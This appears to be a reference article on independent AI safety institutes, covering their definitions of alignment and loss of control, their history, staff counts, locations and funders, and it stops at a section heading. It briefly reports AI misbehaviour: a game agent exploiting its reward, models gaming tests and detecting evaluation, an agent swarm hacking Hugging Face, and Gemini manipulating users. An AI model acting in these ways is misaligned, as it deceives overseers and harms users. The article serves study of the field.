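# Independent AI safety institutes: their alignment research, international coordination and influence on policy

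## What independent AI safety institutes are and how they arose

Independent AI safety institutes are research organisations that study whether advanced AI systems will do what people intend and stay under human control. They are not part of a government or of a company that builds frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their day). The oldest, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley, California, dates from 2000, and most of the others are much younger. Some are non-profit organisations, some are university centres, and a few are companies with a public purpose written into their charters. Most of them work mainly on two problems, alignment and loss of control.

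### Alignment and loss of control

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend. The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment guided by more than 100 experts, defines it as a property of the system, namely how far the system tends to act as people intend and in keeping with their values or norms. Whose intentions count varies from case to case: they may be those of the developer, the user, a particular community or society at large. A misaligned system has tendencies that conflict with those intentions, though it may still be very good at what it does.

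The usual example is CoastRunners, a computer game about boat racing. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI described a program they had trained to play it by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions and comes to repeat the ones that earn reward. Human players understand that the point is to finish the course quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none for progress. In OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions*, the researchers explained that they had assumed the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing. Instead, the program found an isolated lagoon where it collected a high score without completing the course.

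Google DeepMind (2020) used the same game to illustrate a weakness of "reward shaping", the practice of giving a learner small rewards on the way to a goal because a single reward at the end provides little guidance. These small rewards do no harm if they add up to zero whenever the learner returns to where it started, just as a hiker who walks back to the starting point has gained no height overall. But the boat received more reward each time it circled the same targets, so circling became the best strategy for collecting reward, though it was useless for winning the race.

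A program can also become misaligned when its reward is well chosen. In another experiment, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites, researchers trained a program to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the program still went to the old spot, because it had learned to go there rather than to collect the coin.

These are toy cases, but the problem also occurs outside games. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, systems that find loopholes in their tests are now a leading concern among people who design evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Models can also often detect that they are being tested, which makes good results harder to trust.

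Loss of control is the situation in which people can no longer correct, restrain or shut down an AI system. The researchers in the boat example kept control because they could stop the program, change the scoring and train it again. Formal definitions differ in how much has to go wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* requires that systems operate outside anyone's control and that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models, quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), requires only that people lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. A model that sometimes ignored a shutdown command could meet the European definition but fall well short of the report's. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) surveyed a range of definitions and concluded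 that they vary too much to yield a common one.

Severe loss of control can occur only if an AI system is able to undermine human control, has a propensity to do so, and people deploy it where it has the access and permissions to cause harm. Misalignment is the most commonly feared source of this propensity, but a person could also instruct a system to escape control.

Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some think human extinction is plausible. Others expect that AI systems will never acquire the necessary capabilities, or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concluded in February that existing systems showed early signs of the relevant capabilities, but below the level that loss of control would require. Such judgements go out of date quickly. The evaluation non-profit METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research)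 lists on its website examples of things AI systems will probably be able to do at some point. It has removed "finding new cybersecurity exploits and fixes" from the list because AI systems can now do this.

### Independent of whom

Governments, AI companies and campaigners also work on AI safety. A government AI safety institute is a state body that tests AI models or sets safety methods. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) found that the British, American and Japanese institutes were all technical bodies inside government, with a mandate confined to the safety of advanced AI and no power to regulate. The British institute is now called the AI Security Institute. The European Union's AI Office also evaluates models but, unlike these institutes, enforces law.

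Safety teams inside AI companies do much of the same research as the institutes, and they usually have more access to a model than any outsider. But their employer sells the model and controls what they publish about it.

Unlike institutes, campaign groups mainly try to persuade people. The Future of Life Institute's *2024 Annual Report* covers opinion articles, press commentary, a podcast, policy work and grants to other organisations. The difference is one of emphasis, however, as the same organisation ran conferences in Puerto Rico in 2015 and at Asilomar, California, in 2017 that helped to establish AI safety as a research subject, and it paid for some of the early research.

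Several kinds of organisation sit awkwardly between these categories:

- **University centres** are independent of governments and AI companies in what they study, even where the university itself is public. They are not independent of the university, which employs their staff and can stop them hiring.
- **Public benefit corporations** are companies whose charters commit them to a stated public purpose alongside profit. A safety research firm can take this form and still count as an independent institute. But Anthropic, a frontier developer, has the same legal form, so the form settles nothing and one has to look at what the company builds.
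- **Institutes with state contracts** sell expertise to public bodies. METR earns a small part of its income by helping the European AI Office with methods for assessing loss of control, and the UK's AI Security Institute is among its funders.

METR also shows how hard it is for an institute to be completely separate from AI companies. It takes no money from them and refuses donations from employees of frontier developers, but it uses significant free access to their models. It still counts as independent because no government or developer controls it. METR publishes these ties, which are relevant to anyone weighing its assessments.

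An organisation can also move from one category to another. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, listed OpenAI among the research groups that AI researchers had set up to understand and shape AI's effects on society, and noted in a footnote that it had started as a non-profit and become a company. OpenAI ran the boat experiment while it was still a non-profit.

### What the institutes do

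The institutes do five kinds of work, and many do several. Technical research looks for ways to build, train or inspect AI systems so that they behave as intended. An early example is the 2016 paper *Safely interruptible agents* by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, on how to keep a learning program from learning to avoid its own off switch. Evaluation measures existing systems. METR began by measuring what AI agents can do on a computer, from suggesting small code edits to carrying out AI research without human help. More recently it has studied whether agents might take actions that no human intended, and whether people could detect and contain them.

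Governance research concerns the rules and institutions around AI. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) says in its *Annual Report 2024* that its mission is to help institutions make better decisions about AI governance. Governance research, too, overlaps with evaluation. For example, METR prototyped a scheme in which developers strengthen their safeguards as measured capabilities grow, and many developers have since adopted policies based on that idea.

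The remaining two kinds of work, training researchers and convening them, produce few results themselves, but a new field needs them. Both were specialities of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI), a research group at Oxford University. Sandberg (2024), one of its longest-serving researchers, recalls in the history *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* that job applicants often seemed too narrow in their interests. In 2018 the institute therefore started a programme that gave promising young researchers two years to work there and learn. It had been holding conferences for much longer. At one in January 2011, Demis Hassabis spoke for the newly founded DeepMind, and participants passed round an early manuscript of what became the best-known book on the dangers of advanced AI.

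### From the first institutes to the government ones

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Brian and Sabine Atkins founded MIRI in 2000, as the Singularity Institute, to bring about smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible. They assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality. When Yudkowsky first examined this assumption properly, he concluded that it was completely wrong, and around 2003 the organisation turned to what people now call the alignment problem. For some years it put most of its effort into building a community of people who cared about the risks of AI. From 2013 it concentrated on "agent foundations", theoretical research into how an idealised reasoning system would form beliefs and make decisions.

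The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in 2005 with money from the author James Martin. It was meant to last three years and began with three salaried researchers besides the director. AI was only one of its subjects at first, and became a larger part of its work by accident. In 2009 Bostrom started a book on existential risk, meaning threats of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's potential, and the chapter on AI grew into a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). While Bostrom was writing it, the institute hired its first technical AI safety researchers.

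Other universities opened similar centres. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk opened at Cambridge in 2012, with FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, as its founding executive director. The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened at Berkeley in August 2016 under the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The Puerto Rico conference of January 2015 produced a research agenda and an open letter that, by Belfield's count, more than 8,000 people signed. Working computer scientists were slower to accept the field. Sandberg remembers practitioners who doubted that AI safety contained any real science, and FHI's researchers responded by publishing at ordinary AI conferences.

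Much of this early research was theoretical because the systems that worried researchers did not yet exist. Large language models gave researchers something to experiment on, and from 2021 many new groups did so. Redwood Research and the Alignment Research Center both started in Berkeley that year. The Alignment Research Center's evaluation team became METR in 2023, and Apollo Research opened in London the same year. MIRI helped set up a shared office for Redwood and other groups, and it often sent Redwood the engineers who did not suit its own more unusual research.

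Governments began setting up their own AI safety bodies in 2023. Britain announced a taskforce on advanced models that April and turned it into an AI Safety Institute in November, when the United States announced its own. Japan followed in February 2024, and by that autumn Araujo and colleagues counted seven jurisdictions with such a body, which were preparing to form an international network. The British institute had about £100 million and dozens of researchers, which made it much richer than the independent institutes doing similar work. It could compete with them for staff, but it could also pay for their research, as METR's list of funders shows.

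### Why MIRI turned to advocacy

In the same year MIRI, the oldest of the institutes, stopped treating research as its main task. It had moved to a new, engineering-heavy programme of alignment research in 2017. Three years later Nate Soares, one of its leaders, wrote that the effort had "largely failed", meaning that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep working mainly on it. MIRI spent the next two years regrouping. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, then explained the change of course in MIRI's 2024 mission and strategy update.

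One reason was that MIRI thought alignment research was very unlikely to advance fast enough to prevent human extinction. Most of its researchers had answered an internal poll in autumn 2023, and their median estimate was that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks) was nine years away. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models behind the early versions of ChatGPT, had impressed some of them more than they expected.

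MIRI had also become modestly more hopeful about politics, because AI risk was drawing interest it had not foreseen. Yudkowsky's article in *Time* calling for an indefinite worldwide halt to large training runs was the most-read page on the magazine's site that week. Hundreds of scientists and the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Bourgon attended a US Senate forum where the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, opened by asking participants how likely they thought doomsday was.

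MIRI's new first aim was an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI until people understand such systems far better. Failing that, it wanted governments to build an "off switch", the legal and technical means to stop a dangerous project later. Bourgon wrote in the update that policy efforts of this sort "seem very unlikely to save us", but that MIRI knew of no plan more likely to succeed.

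One staff member dissented in a note to the same document, accepting a short push on policy but arguing that MIRI had the greater advantage in research over the longer run. This person thought technical arguments aimed at government scientists, regulators and company decision-makers were scarcer than philosophical arguments aimed at the public, and doubted that much regulation would come within one to three years. A reader on the forum where the update appeared objected more harshly that MIRI would probably gain little political influence and would discourage people from technical research.

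The case for MIRI's shift away from alignment research depends largely on its view that most such research elsewhere was beside the point, because it either avoided the hardest problems or assumed them away. Someone who believes that experiments on current models teach useful lessons about stronger ones has much less reason to give up on research, and the newer groups continued theirs. At the end of 2024, a member of MIRI's communications staff replied to a forum question from Roko that MIRI had a new team for technical research on governance and still did some alignment work, "though much less than before". MIRI is now close to the boundary between an institute and a campaign group, though its charitable status limits how much it can do in Washington.

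### Why the Oxford institute closed

Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed on 16 April 2024. In its closing statement, the institute blamed "administrative headwinds" within the Faculty of Philosophy, which froze its fundraising and hiring from 2020 and decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. FHI had not run out of money or abandoned its aims. It had around 40 staff shortly before the pandemic, and much of the £13.3 million it received from the foundation Open Philanthropy in 2018, then the largest donation in the faculty's history, went unspent.

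Sandberg's history describes a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". One administrator worked out that it had taken 308 emails to get a single small grant into the institute's account after both the funder and the university had approved it. Sandberg also faults the institute for not investing enough in university politics, making serious missteps in dealing with other parts of Oxford, and keeping an informal structure after outgrowing it. In a personal essay quoted in the forum thread *FHI (Future of Humanity Institute) has shut down (2005–2024)*, Sandberg compared Oxford to a coral reef and the institute to a fish that had grown too big for its hole.

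In a short statement quoted in the same thread, the university mentioned a "difficult decision" and thanked the researchers but gave no reason. The freeze and the ending of the contracts are well established, but the only accounts of why the faculty wanted them come from people who worked at the institute. The institute's ideas also had harsh critics, and the student newspaper quoted the charge of "eugenics on steroids" in its headline about the closure, but it is not known whether these critics influenced the faculty.

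The governance team's history supports part of Sandberg's account. It was the largest group in FHI, and in 2021 it left the university to escape the faculty's restrictions. It continued as GovAI after FHI closed, and in its report for 2024 it was planning to hire more staff.

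## How many institutes there are and where they work

Nobody keeps an official register of AI safety institutes, so estimates of their number come from people who compile lists. In 2022, Stephen McAleese estimated that about 400 people worked on AI safety full time. In September 2025, *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (McAleese, 2025) put the number at about 1,100 full-time equivalents (FTEs), a unit that counts two half-time researchers as one. About 600 of the 1,100 did technical research, and about 500 worked on governance, policy or advocacy.

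Besides independent institutes, the lists behind these figures include teams inside AI companies and government bodies. Without those, about 860 people remain, or about 740 under a strict definition of an institute. The lists also miss an unknown number of people, especially in China and at universities.

### How McAleese counted

McAleese looked for organisations using Google and Gemini Deep Research, an AI tool that searches the web and writes reports, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites. For organisations that also work on other topics, McAleese guessed what share of the staff dealt with AI safety. The technical list had 70 organisations with 629 full-time equivalent staff (FTEs), or 604 FTEs without the three organisations that had closed. The non-technical list had 49 organisations with 500 FTEs.

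An earlier version of the post gave slightly different totals, 645 technical and 489 non-technical FTEs, which people still quote. It listed Apart Research, which runs short research projects for newcomers, twice, once with 10 people and once with 40. The corrected version lists it once, with 30 people.

An exponential curve fitted the technical data best. The number of organisations grew by 24% a year and their staff by 21%, so the organisations double in number in a little over three years and the staff in a little under four. McAleese's 2022 model had predicted 484 active technical FTEs for 2025, about 20% below the new estimate. A straight line fitted the non-technical data well, and McAleese describes that growth as roughly 30% a year. But linear growth adds the same number of people every year, so the percentage falls as the total rises, and 30% can only be some kind of average.

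The growth rates are less reliable than the totals. The tables give a founding year and one staff figure for each organisation, so the curve appears to count every organisation at its present size from the start. Google DeepMind, for instance, would enter with 30 safety researchers in 2010, the year it was founded. This makes the early field look larger than it was and hides any growth within existing organisations.

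One reader thought the curve was flattening into an S-shape. McAleese replied that the 2025 data stopped in September and so missed later foundings. The technical list has 15 organisations founded in 2024 and 5 founded in 2025. The missing months explain only part of that drop, because 5 in nine months would make about 7 in a full year. New groups also take time to become visible, so the data for the most recent year is probably the least complete.

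### Taking out companies and governments

Six entries on the technical list are not independent institutes. Four are company teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. The other two are British state bodies, the AI Security Institute and ARIA, which funds high-risk research. The non-technical list has five more such entries: the governance teams of OpenAI and DeepMind, policy staff at the British institute, the European AI Office, and the renamed US government institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

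| Step | FTEs |
|---|---|
| Active technical organisations | 604 |
| Non-technical organisations | 500 |
| Less company teams (Google DeepMind 40, Anthropic 40, OpenAI 25, Meta 5) | −110 |
| Less state bodies (UK institute 75, European AI Office 50, US centre 10, ARIA 1) | −136 |
| **Remaining** | **858** |
| Less two campaign groups (PauseAI 20, ControlAI 10) and a funder (Open Philanthropy 15) | −45 |
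| Less commercial start-ups | about −70 |
| **Remaining on a strict definition** | **about 740** |

The last deduction is the most debatable. The largest of the start-ups is Goodfire, a 29-person San Francisco company that studies the inner workings of AI models. Its research resembles that of several non-profits, and including Goodfire and similar firms would bring the count closer to 800.

About 100 organisations remain after excluding company teams and state bodies, and most are very small. Of the 60 independent technical groups in the table, 36 have five people or fewer, and several have only one researcher. The ten largest employ 212 people, nearly half of the 463 counted in these groups, so the field depends heavily on a few employers. METR alone employs 31, about one in fifteen.

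### What the lists miss

Several readers who work in the field told McAleese the lists were incomplete. One of them, from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, said the center's entry of 10 was far too low and estimated 18 full-time-equivalent technical staff. The same reader pointed out that many Chinese groups were missing, including some that call themselves AI safety organisations. The technical list has one Chinese entry, Yaodong Yang's group at Peking University, with 10 people. The non-technical list has a few more Chinese entries.

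Another reason university researchers are hard to count is that a professor may work mostly on the reliability of language models without calling it AI safety or belonging to a safety organisation. McAleese agreed that the method counts people who work at AI safety organisations and uses that number as a proxy for the size of the field. The reader from Berkeley expected the true number to be higher.

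Some entries count too many people. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25 people, but an employee said that perhaps a quarter of its work concerned advanced AI, since the centre also covers ethics and the humanities. That correction would remove almost 19 people, and McAleese accepted that the estimate might be too high. The two corrections from insiders, 8 more people in Berkeley and 19 fewer in Cambridge, are large for entries of that size, and no outsider could have found either from a website.

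In spring 2026 MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, commissioned a fuller survey. A contractor spent several weeks trying to find every organisation in the field and establish its headcount and annual spending, mostly from public information. MATS planned to publish a formal report later in the year. The contractor ran into problems that any such count will have. Some people hold posts at three or four organisations at once, often because they helped to fund them, and would be counted each time. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative pays expenses for 26 research groups but also supports work on risks unrelated to AI, so only part of its budget belongs in the total. Many websites have also not been updated since they were launched.

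McAleese's figures give only a rough idea of scale. In late 2025, between 700 and 1,000 people probably worked at independent organisations of the kind McAleese looked for. LawZero in Montreal alone has added about 30 since then.

### The San Francisco Bay Area and London

Most of these people work in a few cities. *There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs*, an essay on a forum that many of them read, lists San Francisco, Berkeley, London, Oxford and Washington, and, as smaller centres, Boston, Toronto, New York, Singapore and Cambridge. McAleese's figures show a similar pattern for technical research. Seven of the ten largest independent groups are based mainly around San Francisco Bay: METR, Goodfire, MATS, the Stanford Center for AI Safety, Constellation, FAR and Transluce. Together they have 148 FTEs, almost a third of the independent technical total, not counting smaller Berkeley groups such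 as Redwood Research. Apollo Research, with 19 people, is in London.

The Bay Area had a head start. MIRI moved there from Georgia in its early years to be closer to its donors and the technology industry, and later groups found colleagues, office space and money already in place. OpenAI and Anthropic are both in San Francisco. London is a hub because of Google DeepMind, the researchers who came out of Oxford and, since 2023, the government's AI Security Institute, which is larger than any independent institute in the count. According to the essay on hubs, the British and Californian communities have distinct identities and priorities, and the disagreement between them is useful.

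Published research is spread more widely. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University, found about 30,000 articles on AI safety from 2017 to 2022. According to ETO's *The state of global AI safety research*, 40% had American authors, 19% European and 12% Chinese, and the largest producers included universities such as Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford. The comparison is loose because ETO defines safety much more broadly, including algorithmic fairness and gender bias, and leaves out articles without an English title or abstract. The groups on McAleese's lists that are clearly based in continental Europe have only about 40 people, around 5% of the total. Still, Europe seems to have many more researchers in and around this subject than its institutes employ.

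### Canada

The largest institute founded in recent years outside the United States, Britain and China is LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal. Its founder, Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and chairs the *International AI Safety Report*. Bengio began work on LawZero in spring 2024 and launched it in June 2025. It grew out of Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio also founded, and still has its offices in Mila's building. LawZero is trying to build an AI system that judges what is true without pursuing goals of its own. The system could serve as a guardrail on companies' AI agents.

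McAleese listed LawZero with 10 people in September 2025. By July 2026 it had about 40, according to *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* (Patriquin, 2026). Its executive director, Sam Ramadori, expected it to have 100 within a year and eventually more than 300. With 100 people, LawZero would be more than three times as large as METR, the largest independent technical group, was in McAleese's count.

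This growth depends on government money. In February 2026 the Canadian government signed a letter of intent to support LawZero (Hemmadi, 2026, *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio’s research lab seeks money to expand*). In September Canada and Germany jointly announced their contribution. Riehl (2026), in *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany*, wrote that the organisation had secured C$300 million, but LawZero (2026) described the commitment as "up to" that amount. Even two-thirds of it would be more than the roughly £100 million that the British government institute had in its first years.

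LawZero plans to use the money to hire researchers, open an office in Berlin and build up computing power in Canada with two data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Before the announcement, Ramadori told Patriquin that computing was one of the main reasons for approaching the government.

LawZero is also closely involved in Canadian AI policy. In September 2025 the minister for AI, Evan Solomon, appointed Ramadori to the task force that advised on a new national AI strategy (LawZero, 2025). When Solomon presented the strategy in June 2026, he mentioned LawZero alongside Cohere, a Toronto company that sells AI models. He later said LawZero's work strengthens "Canada's sovereign AI capacity", meaning the country's ability to build and run advanced AI without depending on foreign firms. The government therefore has an industrial interest in LawZero as well as a safety one.

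LawZero says it chose to be a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures", yet it now expects much of its money to come from two governments. It also hopes to sell a product, though its managers do not yet know what form this will take. Cohere is one possible partner. LawZero still counts as independent because neither government runs it and it does not sell a frontier model. But its vice-president of operations, Catherine Saine, has raised the possibility that it might one day offer an alternative to ChatGPT or Claude, which would make it a developer.

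### France and other European countries

McAleese counts two institutes in France, both in Paris. SaferAI, founded in 2023, has 14 people. It studies how AI developers manage risk and grades them on it, and it has helped draft the technical rules under the European Union's AI Act. The French Centre for AI Safety (CeSIA), founded in 2024, has five people. It teaches students and tests the safeguards of AI models, but McAleese classifies it as an advocacy group because much of its effort goes into the French public debate.

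The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance has 10 people in Geneva and focuses on the United Nations. Alignment of Complex Systems (ACS), a group of 5 in Prague, studies how many AI systems and people interact, a kind of technical research that is unusual in the region. Readers of McAleese's post noticed that it left out two European policy organisations, Pour Demain in Switzerland and the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels. Germany has a young network, Safe AI Germany, and LawZero will have an office in Berlin.

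SaferAI, CeSIA and the Simon Institute are all on the non-technical list. This would make sense if technical and policy work depend on location in different ways. Researchers who test language models benefit from living near others who do the same, most of whom are in California. Someone who wants to influence the European AI Act needs to know officials in Brussels and be able to meet them. Some government jobs in this area also require citizenship or a security clearance. Policy institutes therefore have a reason to open in each political centre, where a small one can be useful even if its research would not stand out in Berkeley.

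### Asia, Australia, Africa and Latin America

McAleese's lists contain no organisation based in Japan, Singapore, India, Africa or Latin America. Some exist in these places, but they are small or young, and in Asia governments have often acted before independent organisations did.

Singapore's government designated a research centre at Nanyang Technological University as its AI safety institute in 2024. The city also has a co-working space for people in the field, and the Singapore Consensus on research priorities is named after it. India's government announced its own institute in January 2025 and planned to spread the work across universities rather than build one large laboratory. Academic groups such as the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras already work on related questions, though the Centre deals more with fairness and explainability than with loss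 of control. In Japan, the AI Alignment Network, a non-profit much less well known than the government institute, tries to connect Japanese researchers with alignment research abroad.

Good Ancestors is Australia's main independent advocate on AI safety policy. McAleese's count omits it, which surprised one reader. The charity had argued for a national AI safety institute before the Australian government announced one in November 2025.

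The ILINA Program in Nairobi runs fellowships for African researchers and publishes on AI governance and catastrophic risk. Its work could most obviously inform the African Union's 2024 continental AI strategy and the national strategies that followed. In Latin America, the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub offers courses and research projects to students.

Much of the work of ILINA and the Buenos Aires group is training. A place without senior researchers has to start with training, but its best graduates are then likely to leave for Berkeley or London.

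### Why it is hard to work outside the hubs

Experienced people who can supervise others appear to be the field's scarcest resource. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leaders and funders, and found that many technical organisations had good junior applicants and money to pay them, but nobody with time to train them. A senior researcher can supervise only so many beginners before the quality of the work drops, so these organisations hired people who could work with little supervision from the first day.

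Such caution favours people who are already known. The interviewees said the strongest argument for a candidate was that someone they trusted had worked with that person. Publications and interviews counted for less, and ordinary academic references for very little, because every professor praises their students. An able researcher in Nairobi or Buenos Aires who has never worked with anyone the employers know will find it hard to provide such evidence. These are impressions from conversations, relatively few of them with governance organisations, so they are better evidence of how employers think than of how often good candidates lose out.

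Fellowships are the usual way to open the field to people from elsewhere, but they tend to reinforce its geographic concentration because they do this largely by bringing people to places where the field is already established. The MATS programme lasts 12 weeks and provides a mentor, housing and an office in Berkeley or London. MATS counts more than 450 participants in its first three and a half years. It says that 80% of those who finished before 2025 work on AI safety or security, and the employers it lists are mostly American or British: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, the UK institute, Redwood Research, METR and Apollo. A tenth of those who finished before 2025 had co-founded organisations, including Apollo.

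AI may widen the gap. The managers whom MATS Research interviewed found that senior engineers got far more out of AI coding tools than junior ones, because they noticed when the generated code was badly designed. The managers also expected to need fewer junior people for routine technical work within two to five years. A new group with one experienced researcher and ten students would then get much less value from its students' work. But one could also argue that AI agents now let a lone senior researcher in a distant city do what used to require a team, which would make distance matter less for the few places that have such a person.

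Computing power is a more obvious obstacle. Small experiments on openly available models are cheap, but training a new kind of AI system, as LawZero wants to do, requires more data-centre capacity than most non-profits can afford. LawZero overcame this obstacle because Canada wanted computing infrastructure on its own soil. An institute in a country without such plans, or one without a scientist as famous as Bengio, would be unlikely to get similar support.

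Access to the most advanced models depends less on distance than on relationships. Anyone can query a public model over the internet, but some safety work happens only inside the companies, such as adding a new safeguard to a commercial model without making it worse at coding or following instructions. MATS Research concluded that outsiders cannot study this work. Companies recruit for it largely from their own engineers. Institute staff who have former colleagues at Anthropic or OpenAI, or who meet people from those companies at events, at least have some idea of what goes on there.

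Donors are concentrated too. MATS, for example, gets money from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, all American or British. Outside the hubs, national governments can provide funding instead, but so far few have done so on a scale close to Canada's.

*There Should Be More AI Safety Hubs* proposes starting with shared offices in more cities. Mid-career people often have families and homes and cannot move to California, even if they are convinced the work matters. A local office could house remote employees, new organisations and student groups, and help people considering a career change meet someone who has made one. It might also reduce groupthink, which the essay describes as a danger when so many people in one field live close together.

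The essay also gives arguments against opening such an office. The people capable of running it well have other valuable things to do. A city needs a community to justify an office, but it is hard to build that community without one. And if researchers learn a great deal from being near one another, drawing some of them away from the main centres could do more harm than good. The interviews by MATS Research support this last point, since an office in Denver or Atlanta would not create additional senior supervisors, though it could make use of those who already live there and will not move.

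Montreal is on the essay's list of cities with plenty of technical talent but no AI safety hub. It still gained one of the field's fastest-growing institutes because Bengio was already there, along with a large AI research institute to recruit from and a government willing to provide funding. Few other cities have all these advantages, though Paris, Toronto and Singapore come closer than most.

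## Who pays for the research

Independent institutes sell very little, so they depend on gifts and grants. Much of the money comes from a few people who made fortunes in technology. In the next few years, more of it will probably come from founders and employees of the AI companies that the institutes study.

### How money reaches an institute

The largest funder is Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, largely through their foundation, Good Ventures. Coefficient's staff choose which problems to work on, look for organisations that could help and recommend grants, which the foundation then pays.

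Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes in 2025, over 50% more than the year before (Berger, 2026, *2025 Letter from the CEO*). By September 2026 it was on track to give away $2 billion that year (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). These totals include global health and farm animal welfare. AlgorithmWatch, which scrutinises automated systems and is critical of the field's priorities, puts Open Philanthropy's spending on alignment research at $336 million.

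One institute can receive a large part of such a budget. Redwood Research had received about $9.4 million from Open Philanthropy by mid-2022, and it received a single grant of $36 million in November 2025. In July 2026, after a swarm of AI agents hacked the software-sharing site Hugging Face, OpenAI asked Redwood and one other outside group to analyse the breach. Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told Smith that this kind of expertise "clearly would not exist without philanthropic support".

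Other donors pool their money or rely on outside advice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor is the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, asks several recommenders to read the applications separately and estimate how much good an extra dollar would do at each organisation. A computer program turns the estimates into proposed grants, and the donors make the final decision. The method gives unusual projects a better chance than a committee vote would, because one enthusiastic recommender can be enough. By mid-2022 the fund had given Redwood nearly $1.3 million. Longview Philanthropy, a British organisation, advises wealthy donors individually and runs funds that several can contribute to.

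Founders Pledge, a charity whose members are mostly entrepreneurs, runs a similar fund for global catastrophic risks. The charity's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) lists five grants worth about $1.16 million altogether, including $200,000 that members gave directly. The largest, $500,000, went to the research group FAR.AI. These sums are small next to Redwood's $36 million, but they can pay for a whole project at an organisation of five or ten people.

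METR's largest publicly described grant came from outside the usual AI safety donors. The Audacious Project, a funding collaboration based at the conference organisation TED, raised about $38 million in 2024 for Canary, a joint project of METR and the American research organisation RAND. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project*, about $17 million of this was for METR. The Audacious Project's members include the Gates Foundation, MacKenzie Scott and the Skoll Foundation, who mostly support work on health, poverty and other social problems.

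AI companies also make grants. In December 2023 OpenAI announced a $10 million programme for outside research on aligning superhuman AI systems. OpenAI chose the subject and the recipients but did not determine the findings. Anthropic now has its own, much larger fund but has not yet decided how to spend it.

Governments usually pay through contracts or competitions. Britain launched the Alignment Project in 2025 with about £15 million for research grants, less than Coefficient later gave Redwood alone. The AI Security Institute leads the project, whose backers include the Canadian AI Safety Institute, companies, venture capital firms and philanthropic funders, so some of its money comes from industry. The Canadian and German commitment to LawZero is much larger but goes to a single organisation.

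### How funders influence what researchers study

A funder can influence research by choosing which questions to pay for, even if it never interferes with a result. Founders Pledge noticed that Google was the only large developer to track persuasion and manipulation as a formal capability in its safety framework (its written policy on dangerous capabilities). The European AI Office was about to gain the power to enforce rules on these risks in August 2026 but lacked the staff to test for them. The charity therefore gave $700,000 of its $1.16 million to FAR.AI and Apart Research for evaluations of manipulation.

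Before it received the grant, FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would manipulate users into endorsing mass violence, even though the model refused when a user asked for the same thing directly. Google then built its own manipulation tests and cut the model's compliance on those topics by more than 50 percentage points. The funder was expanding a promising line of existing work. Apart's grant, by contrast, paid for a six-month task force timed to the European deadline, which is closer to commissioning the research.

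The division of labour in Canary had a similar effect. METR used its funding to test whether AI systems can act on their own, while RAND concentrated on whether people could misuse them. Both groups were already interested in these questions, but $17 million for one question makes it much easier to hire for that question than for anything else.

Coefficient also did research to decide what it should believe. *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) describes a "worldview investigations" team that examined the beliefs behind the funder's priorities. An early slogan for these hypotheses was "AI soon, AI fast, AI big, AI bad." One result was a long report by Ajeya Cotra on when transformative AI might arrive. A foundation will pay for work on loss of control if it finds such hypotheses plausible, but will otherwise prefer research on discrimination or consumer protection.

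AlgorithmWatch objects to this funding, which it sees as a sign of how far a speculative scenario about superintelligence now determines who gets resources. Berger answers such criticism by arguing that philanthropy should support causes with a strong ethical argument but no majority of voters and no paying customers. AI safety was such a cause about ten years ago, and Berger says that people found Coefficient's interest in it "really weird". The defence works well for starting a field, but less well once the field advises governments, because voters have no say in which experts a foundation has paid to train. Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?* introduces a July 2026 debate on this question between Berger and Rob Reich, a Stanford political theorist who studies philanthropy's place in a democracy.

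### How much money AI shares could bring

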